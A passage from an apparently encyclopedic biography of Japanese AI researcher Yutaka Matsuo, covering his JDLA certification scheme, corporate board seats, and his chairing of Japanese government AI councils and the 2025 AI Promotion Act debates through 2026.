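The general test also has a large competitor, the Generative AI Passport, a certificate from another Japanese association. In June 2026, 21,752 people took the Passport test, according to クラウド Watch's *GUGAの「生成AIパスポート試験」、2026年6月試験で累計受験者数が11万名を突破* (2026). That was about twice as many as a year earlier and more than in any of the JDLA's five rounds, although the Passport test was open for a month and the JDLA's usually runs over a weekend. The JDLA has discontinued its own generative AI test.

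In 2026 the association began to certify companies as well. Its "C certification" covers whether a company knows what AI it uses, has people responsible for the risks, assesses those risks, and acts on them. In 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, a sponsored interview, Matsuo gave the example of AI tools that employees connect to internal systems without the company's knowledge. He compared governance to a good defence, which lets a team attack with confidence. He left out the internal audits and management reviews that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires, so that smaller companies could take part.

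Before applying, a company must work with a consulting firm registered with the JDLA, and these firms are all JDLA members. The association judges work that its own members were paid to prepare, which weakens its claim to be a third party. Matsuo also said that a certified company could better explain itself after an accident. That is useful to the company, but the certificate covers procedures and does not show that its AI systems are safe.

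### Board seats

Matsuo's longest-standing board position outside the JDLA is at the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes research on general AI modelled on the human brain. He has been its vice president since 2016.

In 2019 he became an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company led by Masayoshi Son. Outside directors vote on the board and supervise the executives but do not run the business. Matsuo also lists himself as an "independent officer" there, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's term for outside directors and auditors who are unlikely to have a conflict of interest with ordinary shareholders. The term concerns their ties to the company and its management, not other roles such as advising a government. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, his laboratory's partner.

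He joined the board of the AI Robot Association in 2024. The association collects data from robots so that its members can train general-purpose models to control them, which is close to his laboratory's research. Since 2025 he has also been an outside director of Panasonic Holdings, a manufacturer. He had long expected manufacturing to benefit from deep learning.

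## Government councils, 2012–2026

Matsuo began advising the government in 2012, as a member of ministry study groups. In 2018 he joined the council on the principles for a human-centred AI society, which still form the basis of the government's AI guidelines. From 2019 he sat on the Digital Market Competition Council, which deals with the power of large online platforms, and from 2021 on the New Capitalism council, which advised Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on economic policy. He was one of many experts on these bodies, and is also listed as an ordinary member of the communications ministry's council on the "AI network society" in its roster of 7 August 2026.

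### ChatGPT and the AI Strategy Council

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In slides dated 17 February 2023, Matsuo wrote that the die was cast and that nearly all white-collar work would probably change, noticeably so within two or three years. He proposed three strategies for Japan:

- Develop its own large language models. He thought this would cost some tens of billions of yen, though the leaders would have moved further ahead in the meantime.
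- Build services on top of foreign models. These could serve the home market, but Japanese firms would have to keep paying fees, as app developers pay Apple.
- Encourage people to use the models. A tool that takes instructions in ordinary language might let companies skip stages of digitisation, much as parts of Africa went straight to mobile phones.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had set up a project team on AI two weeks earlier. In a draft white paper dated 30 March, the team called for a new national strategy and quoted an expert's forecast about white-collar work in almost exactly the words of Matsuo's slide. Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April. On 11 May Matsuo chaired the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council. Jiji Press reported that the council was to consider how to promote and regulate AI.

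The meeting lasted 40 minutes. The official minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight experts. Besides Matsuo, they were:

- Arisa Ema, who had served with him on JSAI's ethics committee
- Atsushi Okada, a lawyer
- Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo
- Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Research
- Yohei Sadoshima, head of the company Cork, who followed the interests of writers and artists
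- Kunihiro Tanaka, head of the cloud company Sakura Internet
- Shinichi Yamaguchi, of the International University of Japan

Kishida gave the detailed work to a team of officials from several ministries, led by his adviser Hideki Murai. He wanted the Council's conclusions to feed into the government's economic and innovation strategies and into international rules, since Japan chaired the G7 that year.

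The minutes do not attribute opinions to named speakers. One member argued that sensible binding rules could help businesses by making the law more predictable, while another preferred voluntary standards wherever possible. The minutes also record a warning that Japan could not write good safety rules for large models without building one, because its regulators would be judging a black box from outside. A member pointed out that Japan already had a 4.7 trillion yen trade deficit in information services, and that its deficit in cloud services alone might reach nearly 10 trillion yen by 2030.

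The Council published its first summary of issues 15 days later, on 26 May. Matsuo summarized it under three headings in slides from May 2024. On risk, those who develop, provide or use AI should assess the risks themselves, and the government should work with them on further measures where necessary. On use, Japan needed shared data systems in fields such as medicine and education, as well as training and support for startups. On development, the government's most important task was to provide computing power and data.

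The government acted on much of this within a year. It subsidised between a third and a half of what major operators spent on computing, and raised its AI budget by 44 per cent to 164 billion yen. In February 2024 it set up the AI Safety Institute to work out how to evaluate AI systems, and in April it merged several sets of guidelines for businesses into one. It also led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

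### From guidelines to a law

On 22 May 2024, the Council discussed whether to regulate AI by law. The Cabinet Office had proposed relying on voluntary guidance as far as possible while considering legal rules for high-risk AI. The members broadly agreed, according to 内閣府's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). But one said that people were talking past each other because nobody had defined "high-risk", and another said that companies should not have to operate in a legal grey area.

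A new body, the AI System Study Group, examined the question in detail. Matsuo was its chair, and Akiko Murakami, director of the AI Safety Institute, was his deputy. The other 12 members included legal scholars, practising lawyers, a consumer adviser and people from industry, among them the JDLA's executive director, Ryutaro Okada. In July 2025 the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, presented the resulting policy as having four main elements: stronger central direction, a national plan, guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, and powers for the state to investigate problems and advise businesses.

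The cabinet approved a bill on 28 February 2025, the Diet passed it on 28 May, and it took full effect on 1 September. The AI Promotion Act works mainly through the government's own duties:

1. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and every other minister, prepares a national AI plan.
2. The government writes guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, consistent with international norms.
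3. It collects information, analyses cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and gives businesses guidance and advice.
4. Businesses must cooperate with these measures, but the Act sets no fines for those that do not.

Criminal law and industry-specific laws still apply. A company whose AI product breaks medical device rules, for example, faces the same penalties as before. The Act adds a way to notice problems that those laws miss, and a supplementary clause provides for revising the Act if necessary.

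### What the chair does and what ministers decide

The AI Strategy Expert Panel replaced the Council in 2025. Its first roster lists 16 members, with Matsuo as chair. All eight members of the Council moved to the new panel, along with five from the Study Group and three company executives.

| Body | Matsuo's role | Members | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council, 2023–2025 | Chair | 8 at first | Overall AI policy |
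| AI System Study Group, from 2024 | Chair | 14 | Whether Japan needed an AI law |
| AI Strategy Expert Panel, from 2025 | Chair | 16 at first | Advice on the national AI plan |

A Cabinet Office roster of 20 November 2025 again lists Matsuo as chair. He was still active on the panel in October 2026, when it assigned him to a working group at a meeting, but the press report does not identify who chaired that meeting.

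The panel's second meeting, on 4 November 2025, illustrates Matsuo's job. Its minutes, unlike the Council's from 2023, identify the speakers. After officials described their ministries' plans, Matsuo set out the points for discussion on the outlines of the national plan and the guidelines, and proposed six working groups to look further ahead. The members spoke in turn, and he summed up by saying that they largely agreed with the direction of both drafts. He then asked each of them about the working groups, and nobody objected.

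A chair therefore influences which questions the experts discuss and what counts as their shared view, but civil servants draft the text. At that meeting, a senior Cabinet Office official said his staff would revise the outline based on the comments and write the specific measures into the plan. The AI Strategy Headquarters then considers the plan, and the cabinet adopts it. Ministers also control the budget, and only the Diet can change the Act.

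The outline committed Japan to using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy and adapting society to work with it. The government planned to revise the outline every year for the time being because the technology was changing fast.

### Matsuo's views on regulation, risk and Japan's chances

In 2026, Matsuo compared AI governance to a good defence, which lets a team attack. This fits what he told the Expert Panel in November 2025, when he called AI the central pillar of Japan's future growth but said it also required great caution and responsibility. He thought Japan had made the best moves available so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction. He wanted the government to use AI itself first and spread the benefits to companies. He thought numerical targets would help if officials designed them carefully and checked the results.

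In slides from March 2025, days after the cabinet approved the AI bill, Matsuo described it as an attempt to promote development and ensure safety together, and as a possible model for other countries. In the same slides, he predicted that models with vast numbers of parameters would find correct answers that humans could not understand, and that more people would trust the results, for instance by taking a drug that AI had discovered. He treated this mainly as progress, but it also makes safety testing more important, because people who cannot follow a system's reasoning have to judge it by its results.

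Matsuo made his most detailed remarks on regulation in an April 2024 roundtable in the magazine *Japan Spotlight*. He said that the EU had chosen strong regulation and the United States had chosen innovation, while Japan and Britain were balancing the two. Asked about the risks, he called for research on making training data more transparent and on preventing dangerous or discriminatory output. The moderator had also asked about the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but Matsuo thought it a poor place to start and discussed the uses of existing AI instead. This was milder than his confident dismissal of runaway AI in 2015, but he did not say whether he had changed his mind.

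Matsuo considered legal uncertainty a more immediate obstacle than strict rules. For example, a language model's training data might include personal information. If someone asks whether the whole model then counts as personal information, a lawyer can only answer that it might, and the employee responsible drops the project. Similarly, a Japanese team training a model on a server in Singapore may not know whether Singapore's copyright law applies. Matsuo wanted the government to create precedents, with published legal opinions, so that individual employees would not have to bear the responsibility. Making the law clearer in this way could well mean more rules in some areas.

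Matsuo said at the roundtable that Japan was losing in digital technology and, like a losing player in a game, had no obvious way to win. He thought Japan should keep making the best move and wait for an opening. By May 2024 he judged that its position had improved from 20 against 80 to 30 against 70. Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, repeated this remark at the Council. Murai was less satisfied and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which could answer aloud in 0.3 seconds, only three months after its video generator Sora.

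Part of Matsuo's optimism rested on how much Japanese companies still had to digitise. In the May 2024 slides he estimated the room for improvement as

$$\text{room}=\text{GDP}\times\text{share of companies yet to begin digital transformation}$$

The share was 52 per cent in Japan and 21 per cent in the United States. By his figures, Japan's room for improvement came to 37 per cent of America's, although its economy was only about 15 per cent as large. The calculation assumes that lagging companies will eventually catch up. It also counts a small shop and a car maker equally. A high share could equally mean that something is holding Japanese firms back, such as the fear of responsibility that Matsuo described.

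Figures that the Cabinet Office gave in November 2025 support him on the use of AI but not on investment.

| Japan | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who had used generative AI | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Companies using it at work | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| Private investment in AI | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| World rank for private investment | 12th | 14th |

Over the same period American investment rose from $67 billion to $109 billion, so the United States extended its lead even as Japan improved. Japan may still have made the best moves available, but the widening gap is hard to reconcile with a rise from 20 to 30 points if the score measures competition with the United States.

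### Arguments over light regulation

At the November 2025 meeting of Matsuo's panel, Naoto Ikegai, a panel member and law professor at Hitotsubashi University, argued that the government should set numerical targets for safety as well as for the use of AI. He suggested comparing the AI Safety Institute's budget and staff with those of its foreign counterparts. He also wanted the government to check whether businesses followed its guidelines. Without such checks, a company's failure to follow them could go unnoticed until something went wrong. For model providers and for AI with a large effect on people's lives, he wanted the government to require more specific guidance and progress reports.

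Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, was concerned that the draft plan had left out dependence on AI, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health. Sadoshima said that Japanese publishers and game companies had done little more than point out the copyright problem, while American AI companies were shaping the rules through court cases. He said the state could not leave the matter to private firms.

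Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC replied from the business side that excessive regulation could impede innovation, and that the government should prefer technical safeguards to rules where such safeguards could reduce a risk. She added that duties that existed only in Japan would raise costs for companies selling abroad. At the 2024 roundtable, Murakami had argued that the technology may change before a law comes into force, whereas officials can update guidelines as they learn. Ema proposed a middle course, in which companies with good governance would gain an advantage with investors, as companies with good environmental records sometimes do.

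Murakami's argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute. But it does not address Ikegai's point, because someone also has to check compliance with a guideline, however recent it is. Murakami acknowledged in 2025 that her institute had fewer staff than its British counterpart. Naganuma's point about costs applies more strongly to rules unique to Japan than to reporting duties that large developers already face elsewhere.

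By 2026 the government had moved somewhat towards the critics' position. In May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposed replacing the debate over how much to regulate with one about "Designing Trust". In July Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and to review the AI Promotion Act so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI.

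### The second plan and other posts in 2026

Takaichi made that promise on 10 July, when the AI Strategy Headquarters agreed on the draft second national AI plan. According to the prime minister's office, the plan concentrates public and private investment on AI for particular industries and on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The priority areas are industries in which Japan hopes to compete internationally, work with labour shortages, and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity.

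At the Expert Panel's seventh meeting, on 26 October, the Cabinet Office presented three working groups. 日本時事新聞 reported that Matsuo is one of six members of the group that will choose indicators for the plan. The group was due to hold its first meeting in November and to settle the indicators and monitoring method by the end of March 2027. Its members have to decide how to measure whether AI has changed the way an organisation works, since a company can buy a tool that hardly anyone uses. They will also discuss whether to use total public and private investment as an indicator, which is easy to count but measures Japan's spending on AI rather than the benefits.

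A separate group of seven, including the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, is considering amendments to the AI Promotion Act. The group is examining the danger to life if people misuse highly capable AI or if such AI behaves unexpectedly. Such unexpected behavior is closer to the accidents that Matsuo's ethics committee discussed in 2016 than to the problems with data and output that he stressed in 2024.

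The government also has a new council on AI and digital reform, whose experts asked the government to clarify who directs regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). Ministers intend to publish interim conclusions at the end of 2026, and the third national plan should follow around June 2027.

Matsuo also sits on the Growth Strategy Council, where Takaichi ordered this round of work on 1 October, and on a government panel on national security. He chairs a council for the Tokyo Metropolitan Government.

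In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended Matsuo as one of 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Jiji Press' *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI*. The panel's task is to assess the effects of AI around the world and narrow the gap in knowledge between countries, but it does not write rules for governments.

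### Government advice and company boards

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank Group throughout his time as chair of the three AI bodies, and of Panasonic Holdings since 2025. He disclosed the SoftBank seat in his slides of 2023, 2024 and 2025, where the career summaries list it next to his government posts. The official rosters of the Council, the Study Group and the Expert Panel give only his university post, though they list members who are executives under their companies.

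The May 2024 slides cover the government's subsidies for computing and include a page on SoftBank's plan to invest up to 10 trillion yen in AI, including chips and data centres. At the Council's meeting that month, a member, unnamed in the minutes, said that the government would need more expertise of its own to avoid "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to steer the people who regulate it. The remark concerned policymaking in general, not Matsuo.

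His laboratory is also connected to the panel's work through the Japan AI Index. At its October 2026 meeting, the panel received the comparison based on that index, and Matsuo joined the group that will choose the national plan's indicators.
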